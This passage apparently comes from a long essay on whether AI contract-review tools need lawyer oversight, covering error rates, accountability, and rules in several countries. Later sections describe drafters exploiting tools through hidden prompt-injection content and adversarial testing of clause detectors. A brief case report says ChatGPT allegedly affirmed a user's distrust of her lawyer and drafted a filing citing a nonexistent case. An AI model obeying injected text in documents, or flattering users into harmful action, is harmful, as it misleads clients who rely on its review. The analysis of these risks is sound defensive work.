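- Good review needs facts that are not in the document, such as the purpose of the deal, the client's tolerance of risk and what its engineers can deliver.
- Somebody must be answerable to the client.
- A counterparty may adapt its drafting to the tool.

Each premise can be true without the others, and each calls for a somewhat different kind of human involvement.

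### Errors that a lawyer might catch

The tools make errors, but lawyers working alone do about as badly in most comparisons, and the software improves every few months. If a tool is as accurate as a lawyer and costs far less, its errors don't seem to be a good reason to pay for the lawyer.

That objection compares a tool with a lawyer, when the choice is between a tool alone and a tool with a lawyer. Suppose the tool misses 25 of every 100 problems, and the lawyer, reading the contract separately, misses 40. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is

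0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10

or 10 in every 100. The less accurate reviewer has removed more than half of the tool's misses. But a lawyer who reads only the flagged clauses removes none of them, and 25 problems remain. The tools' errors therefore justify a lawyer's review only if the lawyer reads beyond the flags.

Some evidence suggests that a person and a tool can do better together than either does alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork in debt cases for details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. With an AI assistant, their precision held steady or rose on all seven requirements, and their recall did so on six. A person with the assistant often scored higher than either the assistant or an unaided person. Some participants relied on the assistant too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes. Court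 paperwork with a fixed list of requirements is easier to check than a negotiated contract, so lawyers may gain less from help with contracts.

Rising accuracy weakens this premise. As a tool makes fewer errors, a lawyer paid the same hourly rate has to read more contracts to find each one, so each error costs more to find. Review will stop being worth the money first for contracts in which little can go wrong.

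### Facts that are not in the document

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for recording how people and AI agents share work, includes an invented example from a legal team. A junior lawyer with an AI assistant is reviewing a services agreement that has to go out that evening. The junior approves a liability cap of 12 months' fees, which looks standard. A partner then notices that the client belongs to a top tier of clients with their own cap structure, raises the cap to 24 months' fees and adds an uncapped promise to cover losses from intellectual property claims. Reading the clause more carefully would not have helped the junior, because the right terms depended on who the client was.

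However, someone could give the tool this fact. In the example, the rule on top-tier clients is in a written policy, and software with access to the policy might have applied it more reliably than the junior did. Suppliers are already building such access. Anthropic lets a legal team enter its standard positions, acceptable ranges and conditions for escalating a contract, and connect the tool to the team's documents and chat. Luminance stores past negotiations and the reasons for each decision.

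Patrick Lavan, a marketing manager at Bloomberg Law, objects that the tools "have only the information you provide". The same is largely true of an outside lawyer on the first day of a deal. The lawyer can ask the client questions, but an AI agent can ask questions too.

Information that nobody has written down is harder to supply. The hospital's finance director may be willing to accept a weak liability cap if the system is running before winter, but may not have told anyone. An engineer may know that the hospital's network can't support a promised connection. Daniels told Stanford Law School that Crosby had handled almost 30,000 deals, and that in many of them a lawyer made a judgment that broke the playbook or any rule the firm could have written in advance. Crosby tried and failed to teach its AI agents to make such judgments. Daniels sells lawyers' work and so has a reason to praise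 it, but the admission is more credible because Crosby would save money on every deal if the agents could do that work.

Daniels also said that five lawyers will disagree more about what good work is the more senior they are. That limits how much context a playbook can hold. If the hospital's own lawyers can't agree on how much risk to accept in return for a lower price, they can't give the software a rule. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* likewise left negotiation to future research, because it requires understanding context "beyond the contract text itself".

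This premise therefore still holds for unwritten facts and unsettled preferences, but it is weaker for anything recorded in a policy or an old email. It also supports involving people other than lawyers, because the engineer knows about the network. The lawyer's job is to ask them and turn the answer into contract terms.

### Someone to answer for the result

A client who receives bad advice from a lawyer can sue, and the lawyer's insurer will usually pay a covered claim. The lawyer also risks professional discipline. The insurance broker Lee Norcross said in The Daily Record's *AI hasn’t triggered flood of legal malpractice claims, but insurers watching* (2026) that AI "does not have a law license to lose." The Law Society of England and Wales holds solicitors accountable when they use AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

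When no lawyer is involved, it is much less clear who should pay. Blomfield, in *When AI Lies*, imagines a corporate legal team whose AI platform wrongly reports that a transaction needs no regulatory approval. The deal goes ahead and leads to losses. A court could blame the business that relied on the answer or the company that supplied the platform, or it could leave the loss with the customer. The supplier will point to its disclaimers and call its product a mere tool. Blomfield thinks the courts may well hold the business that used the platform responsible for its output. A hospital that had replaced its lawyer with such a platform might then have nobody to claim against.

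A supplier could change that by accepting liability in its contract and buying insurance, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) presents insurance as a way to make legal services available to more people. But insurers would have difficulty setting the price. Insurance professionals told The Daily Record that they had seen few or no malpractice claims directly caused by AI. However, they insure lawyers, who are supposed to check the software's work, so their experience is a poor guide to the cost of insuring unchecked software.

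Insurance also pays only after the damage is done. If a bad termination clause leaves the hospital without a scheduling system for a month, compensation will come too late to help it staff the wards. Still, a supplier that has to pay for its errors has a strong reason to prevent them.

Garfield's arrangement shows that a lawyer can be answerable without making the decision in each case. The SRA requires the firm to carry insurance and to supervise and monitor the system, and it expected closer oversight of the early claims. Approving every contract carelessly doesn't make a lawyer's responsibility worth more to the client. As Blomfield points out, a person who can't challenge an output, or who approves it under time pressure, adds little. Someone does need to be answerable, but a well-insured firm that takes responsibility for its software can meet much of that need.

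### A counterparty that adapts

Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure the risk that a supplier will word a harsh term to get past the hospital's tool, because the people who wrote the test contracts were not trying to defeat a particular product.

Lawyers might be no better at finding a term that someone has planted. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) found numerous harmful terms in a sample of current sovereign bond contracts, under which national governments borrow from investors. Some were deliberate changes to standard language that made creditors less likely to be paid. Others were drafting errors, or terms carelessly copied from corporate deals. *Contract Hazards* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2025) describes expert lawyers who find new ways to exploit such flaws, while less experienced drafters add minor provisions that fail to stop them.

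These terms persisted in a market where a great deal of money was at stake. Not every lawyer necessarily overlooked them, since some may have noticed a flaw and decided that changing the standard wording was more trouble than it was worth, but the investor was left with the same flawed terms either way.

A lawyer is harder to plant a term against than a tool is, because the supplier can buy the hospital's tool and try different wordings until the flag disappears, but can't do the same with the hospital's lawyer. A wording that gets past the tool may also work against its other customers. Adding a second tool from another maker would make the supplier's task harder, though perhaps not by much, because the six models that Arbel and Hoffman tested tended to fail on the same clauses. The risk that suppliers will adapt to the tool is therefore a good reason for a review they can't predict. Having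 a lawyer look over the tool's list of flags would do little to reduce that risk, because the planted term won't be on the list.

### Who gains from the word "assistant"

Lawyers and the companies that sell contract-review software would both have reason to argue that it should only assist lawyers, even if the argument were false. Lawyers keep their work under this limit, and the companies avoid blame for the software's errors and reassure their main customers.

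The legal profession has resisted cheaper services before. In 1972 Leonard Jacoby and Stephen Meyers opened a low-cost legal clinic in Van Nuys, California. It charged $15 for a first consultation, and paralegals did much of the work. According to a lawyer writing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the State Bar brought disciplinary proceedings over the clinic's publicity and name, and its disciplinary board recommended suspending both men for 45 days. The California Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1977.

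Suppliers sometimes describe their products as assisting lawyers when the products do more than that. OpenAI says it wants to put "the best intelligence in the hands of the best lawyers", but the same announcement describes a manager who used its legal model to build a workflow that automates the decision to close a case or send it to a lawyer. Garfield's co-founder, Daniel Long, told Computer Weekly in *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) that the service was not about "replacing lawyers", although it did all the legal work before the trial in the case under discussion.

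Lawyers' self-interest does not fully explain the argument that the tools should assist and not replace them. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports that many of the legal experts interviewed wanted people to do the final writing and review, both because they felt personally responsible and because they were concerned about risk. One thought it unprofessional to send out a contract with edits that nobody had vetted. Insurers, who lose money if lawyers' work is bad, also urge firms to verify what AI produces. Some companies profit from the opposite claim, such as Luminance, which advertises negotiation with "zero human intervention".

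The objection is a good reason to give little weight to a bare claim that a lawyer must always review the result. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to name the errors that the review would stop.

### People who would never hire a lawyer

Many people and small businesses sign contracts that no lawyer has read. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users check legal advice from AI, cites a 2022 finding that low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Daniels made a similar point about companies, saying that many can't afford decent help with commercial contracts and probably agree to terms they should refuse. A tool that finds half of the harmful terms would give them some review where they now have none.

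Some lawyers accept this reasoning. Semafor's *New Cooley platform provides AI legal help for startups* (2026) reports that the law firm Cooley has built a platform that analyses confidentiality and contractor agreements for start-ups too young to seek a lawyer. Outside contract review, a freelancer named Tamires Camal Taquidir paid the low-cost service Garfield about £400 and recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees, according to Computer Weekly. The other side had hired a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim. Garfield still engaged a barrister for the trial.

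The main reply is that a bad review can be worse than none. A café owner who knows that nobody has checked a lease may hesitate, ask a friend or insist on a shorter term, but the same owner may sign for ten years if a tool reports no problems. Max Junestrand heads Legora, the legal AI company that helped build Cooley's platform. Semafor reports that he used ChatGPT to write some of Legora's early contracts, which left the company open to huge potential damages.

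In one year, the lawyer on Mondaq read well over a hundred contracts that people had drafted or heavily revised with AI, and found a remarkable number too inconsistent to understand. In one dispute, two companies had written their agreement together with AI, and each was certain it would win. Their lawyers could not establish which country's law applied or which language version controlled. The dispute shows how a long, professional-looking document can give both sides undeserved confidence. However, a lawyer mostly sees contracts that have gone wrong, so this experience does not show how often AI misleads people.

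Research on people who go to court without a lawyer raises a related doubt about replacing lawyers. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that their number in American federal civil courts has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release, but that it is unclear whether chatbots improve access to justice. *The New Pro Se* (2026) distinguishes the ability to produce a complaint from the ability to get a worthwhile result. Better models may not close that gap by themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that current tests do not measure the abilities that unrepresented people need from a model, and that the best performance can improve while the worst does not. For instance, a lawyer will usually notice that a schedule is missing from the uploaded contract, but the café owner may not.

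These replies are reasons to design the tools differently for people without lawyers. A tool could list the subjects it checked, avoid declaring a contract safe, and tell the café owner that a ten-year lease is worth a lawyer's fee. The replies do not justify withholding a tool from someone whose only alternative is to sign a contract without reading it, particularly a small one.

### A routine confidentiality agreement

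Before the scheduling supplier demonstrates its product, it and the hospital sign a confidentiality agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's information. Such agreements make up more than 15% of all business contracts in Luminance's own data, so reviewing every one takes up a good deal of lawyers' time. As far as errors are concerned, a lawyer's review is worth paying for if

chance of a serious error × chance that the lawyer catches it × resulting loss > cost of the review

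Suppose the tool leaves a serious error in 2% of these agreements, the lawyer would catch half of those errors, and the typical loss from one is £5,000. The lawyer's review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × £5,000 = £50 per agreement. If the review costs £100 per agreement, the hospital does better without it.

A playbook can also easily state the necessary context, which is that the duties should be mutual, last no more than three years and allow disclosures that the law requires. The hospital still needs someone to be accountable, but that person can be a lawyer who approves the rules and checks a sample of signed agreements each month.

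The counterparty has little to gain from adapting ordinary confidentiality terms. It might gain more by hiding an unrelated term among them, such as a promise not to hire the supplier's staff or a transfer of rights in the hospital's ideas. The tool should therefore refer any agreement that covers an unexpected subject to a lawyer. It should also refer any agreement with an unusual purpose, even if the wording is ordinary. Two hospitals discussing a merger might sign the same terms, but a leak could cost them far more than £5,000.

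### A ten-year outsourcing contract

Suppose instead that the hospital is handing all its computer systems to an outside company for ten years, under a contract that runs to several hundred pages with its schedules. Assume that the tool leaves a serious error in 10% of such contracts, that the lawyers would catch half of these errors, and that each one they miss would lose the hospital £5 million. The lawyers' review then saves an average of £250,000 per contract. It costs £40,000, so it is worthwhile, and it would remain so until the tool's rate of serious errors fell below 1.6%. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two contracts is so large that moderate changes to them would not alter the result.

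The missing facts matter even more. The draft might excuse the company from every deadline if the hospital fails to give it network access within ten days, which seems reasonable to anyone who does not know that the hospital's engineers need six weeks. Once somebody has asked the engineers, the hospital can add the answer to the tool's instructions, but working out whom to ask is a large part of the review.

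An insurer might cover some of the loss, probably up to a limit well below the contract's value. The hospital's board will also want a person to explain why it should accept a higher price in return for an easier exit in year six. Omar Haroun, head of the legal AI company Eudia, said at a Stanford conference in April 2026 that high-stakes matters remain in human hands and that a human lawyer supervises when legal advice is delivered (Broadband Breakfast, *AI-Native Law Firms Expand, Transforming a Century-Old Billing System*, 2026).

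The outsourcing company has months to negotiate, experienced lawyers and millions of pounds to gain from a favourable term, so it has the time and motive to study the hospital's tool. All four premises apply to this contract, so it needs more than a lawyer's approval. A lawyer who reads every page but never speaks to the engineers will also accept the ten-day deadline.

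## What the law and professional rules require of those who offer and use the tools

In many countries, only lawyers may give certain kinds of legal advice for money, so a supplier of contract-review software is safest if it sells to lawyers or presents its product as something less than advice. Even a company that thought its software better than any lawyer might therefore have good reason to call it an assistant. Professional rules make lawyers who use the software responsible for whatever they take from it. Neither set of rules depends much on how accurate the software is.

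### Unauthorised practice in the United States

American states ban the unauthorised practice of law, which broadly means doing legal work for others without a licence. A café owner may review their own lease, but it is less clear whether a company that sells the owner an automated review is practising law.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) traces the bans to a concern about unqualified people in court. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and described licensing as protection against the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century companies began doing transactional legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers.

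In Texas, a disclaimer can help to make a software product lawful. In 1999 a federal court there held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, was practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeal court set the ruling aside.

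In the best-known current case, the insurer Nippon Life filed a complaint against OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) summarises the complaint. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and signed a release. When she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening the case, he or she said the release prevented it. Dela Torre uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT allegedly agreed that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed dozens of documents that, according to Nippon Life, ChatGPT had written, including one that cited a nonexistent case. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence.

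In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit brought by the insurer Nippon Life. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Misuse Is Users' Responsibility* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the insurer should direct its complaint at the people who misuse the chatbot. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" and argues that a program that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent the insurer alleges. Nippon Life replies that a company is responsible for its tools. It also cites a report in which OpenAI said its AI agents had hacked another company and described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

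Kalish accuses OpenAI of taking contradictory positions, but the two do not really conflict, since a program could draft a useful brief without intending anything. OpenAI's argument about intent is also more relevant to the claims of interference and abetting than to the licensing claim.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and it may settle little about contracts because it concerns court filings. Nippon Life also relied on the older Illinois law for unlicensed individuals, not the 1917 ban on law practice by corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Even if OpenAI clearly wins, the court might not decide whether that ban applies to a company that sells contract reviews.

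Some states have instead allowed new kinds of legal provider. Arizona has licensed law firms with non-lawyer owners since 2021, and Utah has run a supervised trial of new legal services, some of them software-based, since 2020.

### Japan's tests for contract review

Japan's rules deal with contract review directly. Article 72 of the Attorney Act makes it a crime for anyone but a lawyer to handle legal matters for others as a business and for reward. In slides from January 2026, the Ministry of Justice quotes the Supreme Court's 1971 explanation of the ban, which is that unqualified people who meddle in others' legal cases for profit harm the parties and, ultimately, the legal order.

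The law firm Paul Hastings describes how contract software came under suspicion. Somebody anonymously asked the ministry whether a paid AI review service would break Article 72, and the ministry answered that it might. The reply alarmed the industry, and a government working group recommended proper guidelines. Japan's Ministry of Justice (2023), in *Contract-Related Support Services Using AI and Article 72 of the Attorney Act*, then set out its view. A service can break the law only if it meets all of these conditions:

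- **Reward.** The supplier receives something of value for the service. A free tool may count if it steers users towards a paid one.
- **A legal case.** The matter involves a dispute or doubt about legal rights comparable to a lawsuit. A settlement after a quarrel qualifies. A routine purchase under an existing agreement normally does not.
- **Legal services.** The tool gives a legal opinion or does other legal work.

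Suppose the hospital were in Japan and its tool compared the supplier's draft with the hospital's template. The tool could mark every difference, show the template's liability clause and display general commentary on liability caps without normally providing a legal service. It might be providing one if it assessed how dangerous a one-month cap was for this hospital, or if it redrafted the clause to suit the history of the deal. The ministry applies the same tests in principle to generative AI. Most of the products launched in 2026 do what these tests treat as legal work, which is also what the hospital's lawyer would find most useful.

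Even a paid service that gives legal opinions on a disputed matter is normally lawful if a lawyer uses it, personally examines the contract with the tool's results in mind, and personally makes any necessary corrections. The same applies if the user is a company that is party to the contract and a lawyer among its staff or directors works in this way. A lawyer who looked only at the tool's flags, and not at the contract itself, would not meet the ministry's conditions.

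The ministry supplemented these guidelines on 21 August 2026 with *AI Legal Support Services in the Business Field and Article 72 of the Attorney Act*. It reasoned that a supplier that builds a service to give legal advice automatically may count as the one giving the advice, because the user's question only triggers what the supplier had planned. The ministry took this reasoning from a 2014 Supreme Court decision, which treated the operators of a website as the distributors of its obscene videos even though customers started each download.

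But a supplier is not responsible merely because somebody could use a general tool in a dispute. For this, the ministry relied on a 2011 decision that cleared the developer of file-sharing software of helping users to infringe copyright. The ministry concluded that tools for ordinary business work, including contract drafting and review, generally fall outside Article 72 if the supplier did not design or equip them for disputes and takes precautions against such use. A dispute here means one that has already broken out or is almost inevitable.

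A Japanese company can therefore usually buy an ordinary contract review without either the company or the supplier involving a lawyer. The ministry still wants suppliers to tell users that the answers are only reference material and that AI does not make the final judgment in a lawyer's place. Advertising should not suggest otherwise. If a tool can give something like a legal opinion, the ministry considers it desirable for a Japanese lawyer to take a real part in its design, and not just lend their name. That lawyer would help build a service that may process thousands of contracts, rather than read each contract as under the 2023 exception.

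The new guidelines are for business users, and services aimed mainly at consumers may need separate treatment. Courts ultimately decide what Article 72 means. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Compiles New Guidelines on AI Use in Legal Biz*, the ministry plans to appoint an expert panel by March 2027, and new rules could take effect as early as the 2028 fiscal year.

### The Smartlaw ruling in Germany

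Smartlaw is an online contract generator from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. A user answers a series of questions, and the program assembles a contract from stored passages. The Hamburg bar association sued, arguing that this was a legal service the publisher had no licence to provide. Meyer and Luz Barreiros (2025), in *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case*, follow the dispute through three courts, each of which reasoned differently.

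Under the German Act, a legal service is an activity in another person's concrete affairs that requires a legal assessment of the individual case. The Regional Court of Cologne decided in 2019 that Smartlaw met this definition. Its programmers had done a lawyer's analysis in advance, and the customer received a document ready to sign. The court reasoned that there would have been less doubt that the service concerned a concrete matter if an adviser had asked the same questions by telephone. In its view, the absence of a person should not change the result.

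The appeal court disagreed in 2020, and so did the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, on 9 September 2021. The appeal court accepted that a concrete matter arose when somebody used the generator, but attributed it to the user. The Federal Court held that the user's answers did not tailor the document to a concrete case, because the program could not prompt for details of unusual circumstances or go beyond the standard case. Both courts also found that Smartlaw involved no legal assessment, because it followed a fixed scheme of questions and answers and its users could see that.

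This reasoning gives makers of modern contract-review tools little assurance that their products are lawful. Smartlaw was lawful because it could not read a customer's actual contract, ask follow-up questions or suggest wording for an unusual deal, and modern tools can do all three. Meyer and Luz Barreiros leave open how German courts will treat applications such as ChatGPT. They also doubt that a ban on Smartlaw would have protected anyone, since the quality of its contracts was never the problem. They suggest that the law could set requirements for how such programs are built instead of restricting who may profit from them.

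Wolters Kluwer lost the part of the case about its advertising, which had promised "legal documents in lawyer quality". The Hamburg bar association reported that the ban on presenting the service as equal to a lawyer had become final, while the rest of the case was still under appeal.

American regulators have taken a similar approach. In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and may not claim, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a lawyer's work. This approach would let a supplier with good test results compare its tool to a lawyer, whereas a cautious supplier in Japan or Germany has reason to call its tool an "assistant" whatever the results.

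### What lawyers owe when they use a tool

The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, addressed generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which interprets the association's model rules of conduct. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own version of the rules.

On competence, the association's ethics committee expects lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts. They must also verify its output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already checked its summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. A tool made for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it.

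The committee does not say how large the smaller set should be. Suppose a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes. If the tool in fact got 14% of summaries wrong, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

or one in twenty. Twenty good summaries are therefore weak evidence that the error rate is below 14%. To be equally sure that it is below 1%, the lawyer would need about 300 in a row without a mistake. The test also says little about contracts that differ from those in the sample.

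The committee's one firm limit is that lawyers may not leave work that calls for professional judgment, such as advising clients or negotiating their claims, to the software alone. A lawyer may therefore check only a sample of the software's summaries of a hundred leases, but may not rely on the software alone to decide whether the hospital should accept a six-month liability cap.

A firm's managers are responsible for supervision. They must set clear policies on the use of AI and make reasonable efforts to train the firm's lawyers and staff and to ensure that they comply. A partner cannot simply blame a junior who clicked "Accept All" if nobody had explained what the tool misses.

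The duty of confidentiality applies before any review starts. If a tool learns from what users type, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a related danger in *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026. A New York federal judge held that documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged, even though the defendant later gave them to a lawyer. The judge's reasons included the platform's privacy policy, which let it collect and use what people entered. A hospital manager who pastes the negotiating strategy into a public chatbot might have to hand the conversation to the supplier in a later lawsuit. The law on this point is still developing, and courts may reach a different result for a business product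 with strict confidentiality terms.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent instructing the tool and checking its work, but not for the hours it saved. If the tool makes a fixed-fee job much faster, the old fee may become unreasonable. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same for a quick check as for a thorough one, so the reason to be thorough has to come from the duty of competence.

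*Your Briefing*, from the software company DraftWise, reports that the New York City Bar published its first AI framework for transactional lawyers in the summer of 2026, and that the framework lists factors to weigh before using AI on a document.

### England and Wales

English law puts less pressure on suppliers to involve a lawyer. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a few activities, such as conducting litigation and preparing certain documents about land, for authorised people. Reviewing an ordinary commercial contract is not one of them, so a software company may sell reviews directly to the hospital. The pressure comes from the duties of solicitors and barristers, who answer to their profession for work they do with AI.

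*Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, became the first major legal regulator there to issue detailed guidance on AI. It told barristers to treat agentic systems, which carry out several steps by themselves, as high risk. Harvey's playbook review already works this way, so a barrister who took the warning literally would apply it to ordinary contract work.

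The courts have been more specific about legal research. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025 after lawyers had put fictitious cases before judges, the High Court held that anyone who uses AI for research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a cited case exists by looking it up in an official database. But no database lists the clauses that a tool should have flagged in the hospital's agreement, so the lawyer can find a missed one only by reading the contract or having another person or tool read it.

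Even before AI, reading every contract in full was not always the standard. In the Law Society's interview on contract review, Murdoch recalls that lawyers might read only 10% of the employment contracts, leases or commercial agreements in a large transaction to stay within the client's budget. With the tool as an "assistant", they can potentially cover them all. A weak check of every contract may find more problems than a careful reading of one in ten, depending on how much the tool misses. Murdoch's comments are a practitioner's advice and not a rule.

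### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out a detailed duty of human oversight, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In legal work, that class covers systems that help judges and other judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A private company or law firm that reviews a commercial contract is doing neither, so the duty does not apply to the hospital's tool.

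A contract tool could still be classed as high-risk because of another use. The Act's list includes systems that make decisions affecting the terms of people's employment, so software that determines what goes into an individual employee's contract might qualify. Software that only flags a broken cross-reference in the same contract probably would not.

Where the duty applies, Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, without adequate checking. Few rules are this specific about what a human overseer must be able to do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, but a delay would not affect tools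 outside the high-risk category.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires organisations that supply AI, or use it professionally, to take measures so that their staff know enough about it. That duty covers contract review, but it does not require anyone to read the contract.

### Developers' usage policies

The companies that make the underlying models also set conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, including legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI leaves the user to decide what involvement is appropriate.

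Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats legal guidance as a high-risk use and requires a qualified professional to review advice to consumers before it goes out. The company explained at the time that these requirements do not cover dealings between businesses. An app that reviews leases for private tenants would need this review, but a contract tool for the hospital's legal department would not. Google's policy of December 2024 requires less. It forbids misleading claims of expertise and, in fields such as law, automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights without human supervision.

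These are contract terms, which a developer can change at any time. A developer that finds a breach can suspend the account, but it rarely sees whether a professional read the output or only forwarded it.

### What counts as an adequate check

Suppose the hospital's lawyer looks at twelve flagged clauses, agrees with the tool about all of them and sends the draft back without reading the rest. The lawyer has been involved, as OpenAI's policy requires, and remains responsible for the result. Whether the check was competent under Formal Opinion 512 depends on the tool, the lawyer's earlier tests and how much judgment the contract called for. Of these texts, only the Japanese guidelines of 2023 clearly expect the lawyer to examine the contract itself, though the ministry does not say how closely.

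Rule-makers have good reasons to be vague. A standard written for the models of 2024 would already be out of date, and a single rule could hardly suit both a two-page confidentiality agreement and a ten-year outsourcing contract. But with vague rules, a lawyer has to guess what will satisfy a court that looks at the contract after something has gone wrong.

English courts usually judge a professional by what competent colleagues do. If most lawyers read only the clauses a tool flags, that could become evidence of acceptable practice, but it would not be a complete defence. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a mortgage lender's solicitors in Hong Kong had followed the local custom of handing over the money for a property in return for the other solicitor's promise to send the documents. The other solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's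 final court of appeal, found the lender's solicitors negligent even though nearly everyone worked that way, because the risk was foreseeable and they could easily have avoided it.

Microsoft warns users in writing that its tool can miss relevant clauses in long documents. A lawyer who has that warning and reads only what the tool flags would find it hard to argue that a missed clause was unforeseeable.

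## How a drafter could exploit a tool's weaknesses

A lawyer who reads only the flagged clauses will miss whatever the tool misses by accident. A supplier who knows this could also draft a contract to exploit the tool's weaknesses. Deliberate exploitation means writing or presenting a contract so that the other side's tool fails to report an unfair term. The drafter must intend that failure and rely on it to get the term accepted.

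### Hard bargaining, vagueness and mistakes

The one-month liability cap in the scheduling supplier's first draft is harsh, but it is not exploitation, because it has its own heading and the supplier expects the hospital to object. If the cap survives, it will be because the hospital wanted the system enough to accept it.

Vague terms are harder to classify. Scott and Triantis explain in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* why two well-advised parties might both want one. Spelling out a duty costs money when the contract is written, whereas a standard such as "best efforts" defers that cost to a lawsuit that may never happen. If the hospital and the supplier both know that "best efforts" leaves room for argument, neither has misled the other, even if the hospital's tool passes over the phrase. It would be different if the supplier had chosen the phrase because the tool passes over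 it.

Many bad terms are mistakes. Hoffman's *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* suggests that much of the poor drafting in consumer contracts may come from mindless copying rather than a scheme, although firms still try to reduce the claims against them. In *Contract Traps* (2026), the law firm Mintz warns young companies about large companies' standard purchasing forms and attributes the dangers to "clever, or sometimes unintentional, drafting".

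The same clause can therefore be a slip in one contract and exploitation in another, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone. Proof of intent would have to come from other evidence, such as the drafter's emails or earlier versions. Some cases fall in between. For example, the supplier might copy a harmful clause by accident, see that the hospital's redline leaves it alone, guess that the tool missed it and keep quiet. Keeping quiet would hardly be honest, but it falls outside the definition because the supplier did not write the clause to deceive anyone.

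Whether a faulty clause is an honest mistake or a deliberate exploit makes little difference to the lawyer who has to fix it, but it matters a great deal to anyone estimating how often the tool will fail. Honest mistakes turn up in all sorts of clauses, including many that the tool handles well, while a drafter who is exploiting the tool will look for the ones it handles badly.

### Visible terms and hidden content

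One way a drafter can exploit a tool is to use terms that anyone can read but that the tool tends not to flag. The drafter relies on the tool to treat the term as ordinary and on the lawyer to assume that an unflagged term is acceptable. This may take no technical skill, because tools already tend to be weak on clauses that disadvantage the client.

The other kind uses content in the file that is meant for the software and hidden from human readers. *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, by the American judge Schlegel, describes the problem in court filings, where an AI assistant reads all the text stored in a document but a person reads only what appears on the page. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, language models also cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions that somebody else has put in the material. An attempt to exploit this, which security researchers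 call a prompt injection, could lead a tool to leave a clause out of its summary or describe it wrongly.

Even when a supplier uses hidden content, the unfair term itself normally has to be in the readable text, because the supplier will want to enforce it. A lawyer who reads the whole contract can therefore still find it. The two kinds differ more in what happens when the hospital discovers them. The supplier can call a harsh but visible clause an opening position, but a concealed message to the hospital's software is much harder to explain away.

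### A checking tool in the drafter's hands

A company could run its own terms through CLAUDETTE, the unfair-clause detector that Lippi and colleagues built for consumers, and see which clauses it does not mark. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, defeated a detector trained on CLAUDETTE's data. They also pointed out that such detectors give drafters a reason to look for ways round them.

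Checking a draft with AI before sending it is often innocent. If the supplier learns that customers' tools will flag the one-month cap, it may offer six months from the start and save everyone a round of negotiation. The drafter's intention shows in whether it then improves the term or keeps it and makes it less noticeable.

A drafter who tests a contract this way is still partly guessing. The supplier may not know which product the hospital uses, and the hospital's playbook is private, so the same software could flag a clause for the hospital that it ignored for the supplier. A software update between the test and the review may also fix a weakness the supplier found. The supplier cannot tell whether a lawyer will read the whole document, either. A supplier that has negotiated with the hospital before knows more, because the old redlines show which subjects the hospital cares about.

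### Why an average score overstates the protection

Suppose a tool finds 90% of the problem clauses in a test but only half of those of one uncommon type. With 1,000 problem clauses, the results might look like this:

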